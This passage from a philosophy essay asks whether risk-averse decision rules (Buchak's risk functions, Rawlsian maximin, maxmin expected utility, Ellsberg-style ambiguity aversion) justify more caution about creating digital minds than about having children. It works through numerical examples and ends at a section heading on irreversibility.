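The Allais choices give some support to moderate caution, but none to maximin. Maximin ranks A above B but ties C and D, because both might pay nothing. Someone who prefers D accepts a slightly higher chance of nothing in return for a bigger prize, and maximin gives them no reason to do this. The cautious person with r(p) = p² and x = 2 also responds to probabilities in the first choice. If B's chance of paying nothing fell from 1% to below about 0.5%, with the difference added to the chance of winning $1 million, they would choose B over the certain million, whereas a follower of maximin would still refuse it. The Allais choices therefore don't support an argument against creating digital minds that depends on the bare possibility of terrible suffering.

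The choices also concern people's own money. The worst result in the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed is winning nothing, so participants end up no poorer. A digital mind or a child could have a life worse than never existing, and someone else would have taken that risk for them. Even for money, the interpretation is disputed. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak reports Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg's objection that money is really a gamble over what it will bring. Buchak's defence relies on a person's freedom to decide how to pursue their own aims, and extending that freedom to gambles with someone else's life requires a further argument.

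If such an argument succeeds, it also applies to having children. Refusing to create a digital mind or to have a child guarantees an outcome of 0, just as choosing A guarantees a million. If good and bad lives are worth +100 and −100, as before, r(p) = p² rules out creating either kind of mind unless its chance of a good life is above about 0.71. Anyone who uses this risk function to object to creating a digital mind with a 0.6 chance of a good life must therefore also object to having a child with a 0.65 chance.

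The attraction of certainty might seem to favour an exception for digital minds in one way. Suppose that no digital mind has ever suffered terribly, but that many humans have and more will. Building the first digital mind would then end a guarantee that there are no terrible digital lives, whereas having a child would end no such guarantee. Imagine someone who wants there to be no terrible digital lives and also has a separate wish for no terrible human lives in the future. Building a digital mind with a 1% chance of a terrible life lowers the chance of the first wish coming true from 1 to 0.99. If the chance of the second is only 0.1, having a child with the same 1% risk lowers it to 0.099. With r(p) = p², the digital mind reduces the weight on the first wish coming true by 0.0199, while the child reduces the weight on the second by 0.000199, a hundredth as much.

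This reasoning applies the same risk function to both choices, but it depends on a strange way of valuing outcomes. It counts digital suffering separately from all other suffering, without justification. It also treats only the first terrible life of each kind as a loss, so a second terrible human life makes nothing worse. A person who cares about what happens to each child and each digital mind cannot accept that. They care about a guarantee that this particular mind will not suffer, and they give up that guarantee whenever they create a human or digital mind.

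## Whether attitudes to risk may differ between kinds of choice

A person who is cautious about digital minds and risk-neutral about everything else is using two risk functions. Buchak's theory does not allow that, because it gives each person one risk function for all their choices. But it lets some people be more cautious than others, so we can ask why it doesn't let one person be more cautious in some kinds of choice than in others.

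### One risk function or several

The philosopher Brad Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, raises this question with some imaginary traffic laws. In Ohio, drivers must obey the posted speed limit. In California, they may depart from it however they like, as long as they do so in the same way every time. In Nevada, they must use the posted limit as a guide, in whatever way fits the occasion. The expected value rule resembles Ohio's law, since it permits only one attitude to risk. Buchak's theory resembles California's law. Armendt asks what could justify California's demand for uniformity once drivers no longer have to obey the limit.

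Armendt then compares two gambles. In the first, the chooser gains 10 units of value with probability p and otherwise loses 10. In the second, the probabilities are the same, but the chooser gains or loses a billion units, and losing a billion is something like a slow death by torture. These units already measure how much the outcomes matter to the chooser, so the declining value of each extra dollar can't explain any difference in caution. Buchak's theory requires the same risk function for both gambles. Armendt suspects that it may be rational to be more cautious about the second, though he does not claim to have shown this.

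If he is right, someone could use r(p) = p when the worst outcome is −100 and r(p) = p² when it is −10,000, with caution rising gradually in between. A child with a 0.6 chance of a good life, worth +100 or −100, would then score +20. A digital mind with the same chance and a life worth +10,000 or −10,000 would score −2,800. But because this person's caution depends on the stakes and not on the kind of mind, they would have to permit creating a digital mind whose life could be no worse than the child's, and be just as cautious about creating a child who might suffer as much as the digital mind in the example.

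Using a risk-averse function only for digital minds has stranger results, because caution about terrible lives can make one more likely. Suppose a clinic will create either a child with a 0.55 chance of a good life or a digital mind with a 0.7 chance, and that good and terrible lives are worth +100 and −100 for both. Someone who is risk-neutral about children and uses r(p) = p² for digital minds gives the child a score of +10 and the digital mind a score of −2. They choose the child, who has a 45% chance of a terrible life, over the digital mind, which has a 30% chance. They would choose the digital mind if they used either risk function for both.

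Buchak has a related worry about separate risk functions. One of her axioms says that a person can compare any two gambles, and she doubts that this would make sense if different norms governed different areas of life. Armendt replies that comparability alone does not seem to explain why there must be only one function. He also thinks that a single norm might allow different degrees of caution in different areas. A norm that linked caution to the stakes would do this, but a norm that required caution because a mind is digital would still need a reason.

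### Judging one decision by itself

The same risk function can also give people different verdicts depending on how much of their situation they consider. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) begin with a gamble whose outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, each with a probability of one third. With r(p) = p², it scores 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are combined, they amount to a coin flip between 0 and 1, which scores 1/4 by itself. The whole gamble then becomes a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which scores 4/9. The expected value is 1 either way.

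Buchak accepts that people must therefore apply her theory to final outcomes, described fully enough to settle everything they care about. Money is not a final outcome, since someone who wins a million dollars might still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. So even the safe option in the Allais choices is a gamble.

Thoma and Weisberg recalculate the Allais choices with this background risk included. They represent a person's prospects by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million adds 1 and $5 million adds 2. With r(p) = p², the certain million (gamble A) scores about 0.887, and the gamble with a 1% chance of winning nothing (B) scores about 0.900. The person now prefers B to A, so they no longer have the preference that Buchak's theory was meant to explain. They still prefer D to C, and both choices match the expected value rule for these values.

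A standard deviation of 0.2 is already a favourable assumption for Buchak, because it implies that the person is more than 99.99997% sure their life without the million will be worse than the life they would normally expect with it. With that much background risk, Thoma and Weisberg find no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ that produces both A and D. If they halve the standard deviation, values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 produce both, but the person must then be almost perfectly certain that no misfortune will cancel out the benefit of the money.

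Buchak's first reply is a different model, in which $5 million adds only 1.3 and the curves are lopsided, because having a million makes the worst outcomes much less likely. A person with r(p) = p² then chooses A and D again. But making the curves lopsided also narrows them, to a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the model still allows for little bad luck. Her second reply is that people should take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value. If the million really were guaranteed to be worth 1, their reasoning would be sound, even if they misapply it to real money. The theory may still hold as an account of idealised choices, but whether to create a digital mind is a real choice with plenty of background risk.

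That background can change whether a digital mind should be created. Considered alone, a digital mind with a 0.6 chance of a good life scores −28 under r(p) = p². Suppose its creator also cares about some other people, whose lives will together be worth 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800, with each total equally likely whatever happens to the digital mind. The score is 240 without the digital mind and 250.4 with it, so the creator should now create it. The digital mind's chances and the creator's risk function are unchanged. Creating it raises the score because a bad digital life now produces the worst overall outcome only if the other people's lives also go as badly as they can.

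A child with a 0.6 chance of a good life would get the same two verdicts. Someone could refuse to create the digital mind by considering it alone, accept the child by considering it as part of everything else in life, and sincerely believe that they had used the same rule both times. Zhao's argument about long series of choices depends on a similar effect, which here appears in a single choice.

The effect is much weaker when the stakes are large compared with the background. If the digital mind's life would be worth either +10,000 or −10,000, creating it scores −2,800 when judged alone and lowers the score of the wider prospects by about 2,723. A cautious person who fears suffering on that scale would refuse to create it under either description.

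One could answer that every evaluation has to leave out some details and that choosers may decide which. Thoma and Weisberg discuss a version of this view from the decision theorist Edward McClennen, but they object that the same details will matter to the same person in other choices. Whether or not they are right, a person who ignores the background when deciding whether to create digital minds has no obvious reason to include it when deciding whether to have children.

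The starting point of a comparison can also influence attitudes to risk. Armendt notes that people tend to prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of winning $1,000, but would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 than a sure loss of $490. A couple who have always expected to have children may see childlessness as a loss and gamble to avoid it, but see a world without digital minds as the status quo. Armendt thinks it could be rational to treat gains and losses differently, but that not every choice of starting point is rational.

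### How risk-taking varies in practice

Many people seem to be bold in one part of life and timid in another. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 American students how likely they were to do 101 risky things, and how risky each seemed. The activities covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, and included co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. They then kept the ten most informative activities in each area and retested 121 students a month later. They classed a student as risk-averse in an area if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. Nobody was risk-averse in all five areas, and only four were risk-seeking in all five.

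In the second round, the students also rated the benefits they expected from each activity. This let Weber and colleagues separate how risky something seemed to a student from how much the student minded risk. Of the 116 students analysed, 99 tended to avoid what they considered risky in at least one area and were not drawn to it in any. Most of those willing to do dangerous things thought the danger was small or expected a large benefit. The differences between areas came mainly from these beliefs, rather than from students liking risk in one area and disliking it in another.

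If the same is true of digital minds, people who oppose creating them but approve of having children may be applying one rule to both, and may think that digital lives are likely to go worse. But another explanation is possible, because how strongly a student in the study avoided perceived risk in one area did not predict how strongly they avoided it in another. These estimates were rough, since each used only ten activities, but they do not suggest that every student had one fixed degree of caution.

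Later research has found both general and specific attitudes to risk. According to *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries*, Hanoch and colleagues found that extreme-sports enthusiasts took more recreational risks than other people but were not especially reckless with their money or health. Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk-taking and, as *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports, attributed about half of the variation they could explain to a general attitude and the rest to attitudes in particular areas. But the measures agreed poorly, with average correlations of only 0.03 to 0.20 according to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*.

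Some apparent differences between areas may therefore be differences between tests. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They also found low agreement between measures and questioned whether the measures capture the same thing. Tests in which people choose between gambles come closest to measuring a risk function, but these covered only a few areas related to money. Their average reliability was about 0.25, where 1 means no random error, compared with about 0.6 for questions about people's general willingness to take risks.

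Better measurements would still only describe people's attitudes to risk. Even if most people had a separate risk function for digital minds, the clinic would still choose the child with the worse prospects. Anyone who defends the exception has to name a feature of the choice that calls for more caution. One candidate is that somebody else bears the risk, as happens when a digital mind is created. This feature already seems to affect how people behave, since *Beyond money* notes that doctors make different choices for their patients than for themselves.

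### Choosing for someone else

Pettigrew's argument about extinction borrowed Buchak's principle for choosing on behalf of other people, which Mogensen (2024) sets out in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Under this principle, if you know how the other person feels about risk, you should use their risk function. If you don't, you should assume they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", so that they could not reasonably complain that you took too big a risk. Buchak concludes that we should give much more weight to the worse consequences when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people.

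This gives a person a good reason to use more than one risk function. They can be as bold as they like with their own savings, because only they stand to lose, and still be cautious with someone else's life. It also gives them a reason to consider the risk to each possible mind separately, without offsetting it against the prospects of others, since that mind would have to live with a bad result.

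Buchak suggests that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. Someone this cautious gives a half chance of doing better a weight of only one sixth, which corresponds to a risk function of about r(p) = p^2.6. If a good life is worth +100 and a bad one −100, this function permits creation only when the chance of a good life is above about 0.76. The child in the earlier table, with a 0.95 chance of a good life, scores about +75, and the digital mind, with a 0.6 chance, scores about −47.

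The principle therefore supports both familiar verdicts, but only because the probabilities differ. Parents don't know before their child exists how it will feel about risk, so they too must assume that it will be cautious. A child with a 0.6 chance of a good life would get the same −47. The only difference might favour digital minds, because a developer might know their attitude to risk in advance. But a company could design minds that love danger and then claim to have their permission to take chances with their lives. That is not what Buchak means by respecting other people's attitudes.

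### People who may never exist

Mogensen argues that the principle fails when our choice affects who exists. He begins with a case like Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two policies, in which two people both prefer the same arrangement, although the two options differ only in who gets which benefit. In his version, both people have the common Allais preferences, so both prefer the arrangement that gives one of them A and the other D to the one that gives them B and C. A rule based only on total welfare gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes requires us to score each person's prospects first and then combine the scores.

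Pettigrew, who relies on total welfare, replies that we need to justify to the people we affect only our risk function, not the choice it leads to. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because every risk function permits the arrangement that both people dislike, so pointing out that we used theirs shows them no particular respect.

Scoring each person's prospects requires a welfare level for that person in every possible outcome. Someone who does not exist in an outcome has no welfare there, Mogensen argues, any more than logic has a temperature. He considers three ways around this:

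- We could consider only people who are certain to exist. The principle would then be silent about anyone whose existence is in doubt.
- We could give non-existent people a welfare level of zero. Some philosophers accept this, but Mogensen finds it incredible.
- We could score each person's prospects on the assumption that they exist, then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about who will exist. In one of his examples, adding a person with a life worth living to one possible outcome lowers the overall score from 6.67 to 4.56. The addition means that two outcomes now contain the same people, so the method combines them before scoring the whole gamble, which is the mistake that Thoma and Weisberg warn against.

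The objection is less damaging if creation is certain to succeed and only the quality of the new life is uncertain. We can then score the mind's prospects, although we can't compare them with how the mind would have fared if nobody had created it. (The 0 in the earlier table must be the value of an outcome without this mind, not a level of welfare for the mind itself.) In practice, a developer may not know whether a system will be conscious, and a couple may not know whether they will conceive, so Mogensen's problem affects both. If we have to abandon Buchak's principle for people who may never exist, it no longer supports special caution about digital minds. If we can repair it, it protects possible children as well.

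### Weinberg's standard for parents

Rivka Weinberg, a philosopher at Scripps College, regards having a child as imposing a risk on someone else, partly for the parents' own benefit. As Jensen explains in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, a review of her book of the same name, her first principle is that parents may impose a risk only if it would not be irrational for them to accept it as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children on the same terms. Her second principle is that they must want and intend to raise, love and nurture the child.

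Under the first principle, parents assume that they will exist, so they need not compare a life with non-existence. The principle rules out knowingly taking a substantial risk of a disease such as Tay-Sachs or Huntington's, but it permits passing on colour-blindness or extra fingers. In an interview for Quartz's *When is it immoral to have children?*, Weinberg says that reasonable people disagree about which risks are acceptable, as they do about bungee jumping, so her theory "errs on the side of permissibility". She still thinks it is wrong to have a child who would grow up in abject poverty, without clean water or basic healthcare.

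We can apply the same standard to digital minds. If it would be irrational to accept a 40% chance of a terrible life as a condition of being born, then nobody should impose that chance on a child or a digital mind. Jensen complains that Weinberg never explains why a 25% chance of inheriting a disease should be too high, or says whether 5% would be acceptable. Without a stated limit, someone could accept 5% for children but insist on 0.1% for equally bad digital lives, and we couldn't use the principle to work out which figure was wrong. We could still conclude that at least one was wrong if the risk and the permission people get in return for accepting it are the same in both cases.

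The permission may not be equally valuable in both cases, however. Bradley and Saad point out that raising children matters a great deal to many people. Those people might rationally accept a fairly large risk in exchange for being allowed to do it. Permission to build digital minds would be worth less to most people, so they should accept less risk for it. Weinberg reasons similarly about large families. She tells Quartz that parents gain less from each additional child, and that by the fifth the gain is too small to justify the risk.

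Her second principle is even stricter about commercial projects. It rules out a project like OpenMind's creation of Emma, however good the mind's prospects are, because the company does not intend to love and nurture it. Weinberg's principles could thus rule out most digital minds that companies would want to build while permitting most births. They would also permit a digital mind whose creators wanted to raise it as their child, if its prospects were as good as an ordinary baby's.

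## Whether deep uncertainty separates digital minds from children

Prospective parents can judge a child's prospects from past human lives, but developers have no such record of digital ones. Deep uncertainty means knowing too little to assign one definite probability to each outcome. If deep uncertainty calls for extra caution, and we face it about digital lives but not about children's, someone could be more cautious about digital minds without making an exception for them.

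There are two main ways to turn this thought into a rule. One applies maximin only in special situations, and the other uses ranges of probability instead of single values.

### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Rawls defended maximin for one very unusual choice. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives three conditions that he thought must hold before maximin is rational:

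- The choosers have no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- The option that maximin picks guarantees an acceptable minimum, and they care relatively little about gaining more than that.
- Every other option could turn out in a way that they could not accept.

Rawls thought the original position meets all three. His principles guarantee everybody basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, whereas maximising welfare might sacrifice some people's liberties to benefit others. He denied that this caution is a matter of temperament. People who enjoy risks still insure their homes, and even a keen gambler should be careful in the original position, since a repressive society might leave them few chances to gamble.

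Harsanyi thought that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat every position in society as equally likely. For a digital mind, equal chances of a good life worth +100 and a bad life worth −100 give an expected value of 0, the same as creating nobody. But if we add a third equally likely possibility, a dreadful life worth −10,000, the expected value falls to about −3,333. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and someone who knows very little has no good reason to prefer one division to another.

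In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) defends the precautionary principle, which is roughly that we should act against serious threats before science has fully established them. Critics call the principle vacuous, extreme or irrational. Gardiner replies that it has a reasonable core, which applies only when Rawls's three conditions hold.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets these conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. Stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production, which is little compared with a catastrophe. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that a permanent loss of this size would delay a doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062.

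Gardiner later added a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's principle, arguing that a handful of practices from navigational systems fit our intuitions about precaution better. Caution about digital minds could therefore be reasonable even if it did not meet his conditions. Its defenders would then need to describe the practice they had in mind and show why it does not cover births.

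### How the two kinds of creation fare

| Condition | Digital mind | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable probabilities | Yes, for most designs | Usually not |
| Little to gain beyond the guaranteed minimum | Disputed | Disputed |
| Creation could have an unacceptable outcome | Yes, a life of terrible suffering | Yes, a life of terrible suffering |
| The threat is realistic | Only if machines that suffer are a credible prospect | Yes, such lives have already occurred |

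The first row shows the clearest difference in favour of special caution about digital minds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later said the first condition plays a minor role and the second and third are crucial. If he was right, knowing the odds does not by itself exempt parents from maximin. Gardiner's fourth condition fits children better than digital minds, because we already know that humans can suffer terribly.

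Much therefore depends on the second condition. The guaranteed minimum here is a world without the new mind. Häyry points out that a child who is never created does not exist to miss a life. The same is true of a digital mind, so if this makes forgoing a good digital life a very small loss, it does the same for forgoing a child's good life.

If a billion miserable digital lives would be a catastrophe, it is hard to see why a billion happy ones would matter little. People who worry about the quantity of digital suffering could reply that suffering matters more than happiness, or that creating happy beings isn't a benefit at all. Both are serious positions, but they also weaken the case for having children.

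A more promising defence is that prospective parents would usually give up far more by not having children than creators of digital minds would by not creating them, as Bradley and Saad's point about raising children suggests. The second condition would then hold for most people considering creating digital minds and fail for most prospective parents. Restricted maximin would therefore forbid creating digital minds but not having children, while applying the same conditions to both.

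Rawls's choosers, however, are deciding about their own lives, so whoever might suffer the worst outcome would also enjoy the gain. When people have a child, the parents enjoy much of the gain, but the child has to live the life if it turns out badly. A strong desire can justify taking a risk with your own life, but it is a much weaker reason for taking one with someone else's. This version of the rule would also exempt a company with billions of dollars at stake, or a lonely person who longed to raise a digital child, but still apply to a couple who only mildly wanted a baby.

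According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. If a life of agony is one of these outcomes, the condition holds for both children and digital minds, because neither the parents' joy nor a medical discovery that a digital mind might make can outweigh it.

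The condition fails for a policy of universal childlessness, since most of us would not accept a world without people, but it holds for one couple's decision. Rawls's conditions therefore support treating digital minds and children differently only if we give most weight to the first condition, which he thought mattered least.

### A rule for ranges of probability

A better way to account for deep uncertainty is to let caution depend on how much we know. *Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) analyses a rule that does this. The chooser calculates the expected value of each option under every probability they consider plausible, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

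Suppose the evidence shows only that a digital mind's chance of a good life is between 0.4 and 0.8, and a child's between 0.93 and 0.97. These ranges are invented, like the single figures in the earlier table, and a good life is again worth +100 and a bad life −100.

| | Plausible chance of a good life | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60 |
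| Child | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.93 × 100 − 0.07 × 100 = +86 | 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 100 = +94 |

Creating nobody is worth 0, so the rule forbids creating the digital mind and permits having the child, without needing an exception. If a couple risked passing on a disease that doctors barely understood, and their child's chance of a good life was between 0.4 and 0.8, having the child would also score −20. Creating a digital mind with a range of 0.93 to 0.97 would score +86. With these values, the rule permits creation whenever the lowest plausible chance of a good life is above 0.5.

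A chooser who assigns a single probability gets the same answer as under the expected value rule. A chooser who cannot exclude any probability between 0 and 1 gets −100, the same as under maximin. Someone who wants to judge the creation of digital minds as severely as maximin does must therefore claim to know nothing about how those minds' lives would go.

The two verdicts also differ in strength. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if its expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's lowest. Having the child passes both tests, since its lowest expected utility is +86. Refusing to create the digital mind passes only the second, because creating it would be better if the true chance were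 0.8. So people who accept the same evidence could more reasonably disagree about the digital mind than about the child.

This is a different kind of caution from Buchak's. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to attend to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding pessimistically when we can't assign sharp probabilities, and the other is giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when we can.

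The two kinds of caution lead to different choices once the probability is known. If researchers establish that a digital mind's chance of a good life is exactly 0.6, someone who judges by the lowest expected value now gets +20 and may create it. Someone with r(p) = p² gets −28 and still refuses, because their caution didn't depend on the probability being unknown.

### The Ellsberg choices

The best-known evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities comes from an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but you aren't told how many of each. You choose a colour and an urn, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has your colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

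No single probability fits these preferences. Someone who prefers red from A to red from B seems to think that B has less than a 50% chance of producing red and, if they also prefer black from A, less than a 50% chance of producing black. But the ball must be one or the other, so the chances must add up to 100%. A risk function does not remove the contradiction, because as long as r rises with p, preferring A still means assigning a lower probability to winning with B.

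A range of probabilities does fit. Suppose you think urn B contains between 40 and 60 red balls and you value every dollar equally. A bet on either colour from B is worth between $40 and $60. If you judge each bet by its lowest value, a bet on B is worth $40 and a bet on A is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions will choose as if they followed this rule with some set of probabilities. Three of the conditions are fairly standard. The fourth weakens the independence axiom, which the Allais choices violate. It requires your preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same guaranteed outcome, but allows it to change when both are mixed with the same uncertain one. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you consider tossing a coin to choose between them at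 least as good as either.

The urns illustrate this last condition. If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B, you have a 50% chance of winning, however many red balls there are. The two bets offset each other's uncertainty, so the coin-toss bet is worth $50, though a bet on either color alone is worth only $40.

According to Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, the same attitude gives donors a good reason to divide their money between several charities. It has odder results when applied to creating minds. Suppose two designs of digital mind each have between a 0.4 and 0.8 chance of a good life. They depend on opposite answers to an unsettled question about consciousness, so the two chances always add up to 1.2. Each design by itself scores −20 at worst, but together they score +40 whatever the answer is. The rule therefore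 forbids creating either mind alone but permits creating both.

Creating both minds does not improve the prospects of either, because neither can share in the other's good fortune. In this respect it differs from hedging by dividing a gift, as a donor might. Someone who thinks we should consider the risk to each mind separately would create neither. The same problem would arise for two children whose chances were related in the same way as the minds' chances.

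### Whether it is rational to avoid unknown odds

An orthodox critic would say that the Ellsberg preferences are a mistake. If you have no reason to expect red more than black from urn B, you should give each a probability of 50%, which makes a single bet on B as good as a bet on A. A defender can reply that the 50% for urn A comes from counting the balls, while the 50% for urn B comes from having no information, and that a reasonable person may respond to that difference.

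Free information is a harder problem for the defender. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Its lowest expected value is $50. A friend who has seen the coin and a ball drawn from urn B offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, your chance of having won equals the unknown chance of red, and if they don't, it equals the unknown chance of black. Both chances are between 0.4 and 0.6, so either answer lowers the ticket's lowest expected value to $40, and you would have paid not to hear it. The cautious chooser in the Allais case has the same problem and the same imperfect defences.

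The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein are prominent critics of ambiguity aversion. Nehring (2016) observes that they seem to doubt the notion of ambiguity itself, as well as the models of people's preferences. Nehring also objects that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste tends to obscure the ambiguity.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's preferences. If someone refuses to create a digital mind, we can represent them as having a range of probabilities that reaches down to 0.4, but we can't tell from the refusal whether the 0.4 reflects poor evidence or distaste. A person could apply the same rule to children and digital minds and still favour one of them by choosing ranges that produce the result they want. To show that they are treating the two alike, they need evidence for the ranges that doesn't depend on how they want to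 choose.

### What we know about human and digital lives

People can tell us how their lives are going, and surveys often ask them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. These ratings alone don't tell us the chance of having a good life. *A rational route to transformative decisions* (Villiger 2021) discusses an objection by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs that we can compare two people's scales only if they share two fixed points. Without these, one person's 6 might describe a better life than another person's 8.

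A neutral point, at which a life is neither good nor bad overall, would let us count good and bad lives. It would not tell us how good or bad they are, which we assume we know when we use the figures +100 and −100. Most rating scales do not mark a neutral point. Surveys also miss people who died young or are too ill to answer. A child's range should therefore probably be wider than 0.93 to 0.97. But the rule would forbid an ordinary birth only if the range reached below 0.5, which requires taking seriously, as Metzinger does, the possibility that most such lives are bad.

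We lack even an agreed way to recognise a digital mind. Metzinger's *Applied ethics* points out that consciousness researchers have no widely accepted theory, no agreed methods and no full agreement about what they are trying to explain. He calls the result "epistemic indeterminacy", meaning that we know neither that conscious machines will inevitably appear nor that they never will. The expert forecasts that Caviola and Saad collected in 2025 show how much opinions vary, but nobody could check them against a known digital mind.

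Laboratories can test whether an AI system avoids certain tasks or describes itself as distressed, but the results are hard to interpret. Certain kinds of learning are evidence of consciousness in animals partly because animals share some of our evolutionary history and biology. AI systems do not share these, and developers can build one that displays a supposed sign of consciousness without the process the sign was meant to detect. A system trained on human writing may also describe feelings whether or not it has any. Theories of consciousness do not resolve the uncertainty, because several of the best-known ones, on a natural reading, imply that networks of fewer than ten units are conscious.

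Under the lowest-expected-value rule, when a system's life might be bad, the theory that gives it the highest chance of being conscious determines the verdict, however many other theories disagree. Suppose a system has between a 1% and a 30% chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a chance of a good life between 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose also that a conscious life has an expected value of −20 when that chance is 0.4, and that the system would bring humans benefits worth 5. Its lowest expected value is then 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1, and the rule forbids building it. If researchers could lower the top of the first range from 30% to 20%, the lowest expected value would be +1, and the rule would no longer forbid building it.

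Some digital minds would be much easier to understand than others. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one after another with silicon chips that do the same job. If the person's experiences changed greatly during the process, we could switch back and forth between two nearby stages, and a red apple might look red, then green, then red again without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the finished silicon brain would have the same kinds of experience as the original.

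If he is right, a faithful computer copy of a human brain would also feel much as we do, and we could use what we know about human lives to predict a good deal about how its life would go. The range of ways its life might go could be nearly as narrow as a child's, if we also knew how people would treat it. Deep uncertainty is therefore a reason for caution about unfamiliar kinds of mind, and only some digital minds are unfamiliar in this way.

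### Unknowns for parents, and unknown benefits

Prospective parents face unknowns too. As Villiger explains, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't know what being a parent would be like for them, so they can't say how much they would value it. Pettigrew suggests that they treat this value as one more uncertain fact and ask people who are already parents. In his illustration, 70 out of 100 parents rate parenthood at 12, 20 rate it at 2 and 10 rate it at −5, which gives an expected value of 8.3.

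Paul's argument is about the parents' experience, whereas the worst-case argument is about the child's. Pettigrew's remedy works for both, because people who were once children can testify about their lives. Paul also accepts that we can judge some experiences, such as being eaten by a shark, without having had them, so we don't need to know exactly what digital agony would feel like to know that it would be bad. But we lack trustworthy testimony about how often digital minds would experience it.

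The future is a more serious unknown for parents. Gardiner quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says that over the period relevant to climate change, society will change in ways that are "utterly unpredictable to us now". A child born today may live through much of that period, so past lives may be a poor guide to the child's. If this widens the child's range to 0.6–0.97, the lowest expected value falls to +20 and the rule still permits the birth. If the range becomes 0.45–0.97, the lowest value is −10 and the rule forbids it. Parents who dismiss the 0.45 because they feel hopeful about the future cannot consistently object when a developer dismisses the 0.4 for the same reason.

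Deep uncertainty includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Gardiner says of climate science that its uncertainties "cut both ways", and the digital mind's expected value likewise ranges from −20 to +60. The minimax regret rule takes both ends into account by choosing the option that could fall least far short of the best alternative. Creating the mind could be worse than refusing by up to 20, if its chance of a good life is 0.4. Refusing could be worse than creating it by up to 60, if that chance is 0.8. Minimax regret therefore favours creating it.

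The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson defends maximin, replying that precaution means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones. Deep uncertainty alone does not settle which rule to use. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when good digital lives are never created has a reason to reject minimax regret here, but must then also say that people who would have had good human lives lose nothing by never being created.

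Another way to favour the bad outcomes is to be pessimistic about the evidence. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. John Harris and Søren Holm object that treating evidence so unevenly would distort our beliefs and might do more harm than good in the long run. The lowest-expected-value rule does not require this uneven treatment. A person can assess the evidence impartially, accept that 0.4 and 0.8 are both plausible, and be pessimistic only when deciding what to do. If they also leave out the hopeful evidence when setting the range, they count the same caution twice.

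Caution that comes from ignorance should also change as we learn. If better evidence narrowed the digital mind's range to between 0.55 and 0.65, the lowest expected value would rise to +10, and the rule would permit creating it. If the range narrowed to between 0.42 and 0.48, the highest expected value would be −4, and the ordinary expected value rule would forbid creation even without ambiguity aversion. Metzinger's premise that the risk is incalculable would no longer hold in either case. Someone who would still refuse at 0.55 to 0.65 cannot be refusing because the odds are unknown. If they would accept a child with that range, they need another reason for treating the digital mind differently.

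## Whether irreversibility and mass copying separate digital minds from children

Our evidence about digital lives may improve, so a developer can wait before deciding whether to create a mind. Supporters of special caution often add that nobody can undo the creation of a mind, and that a company could copy one faulty design a million times. If these points are true of digital minds but not of children, a person could apply the same decision rule to both and still treat them differently.

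### The value of waiting

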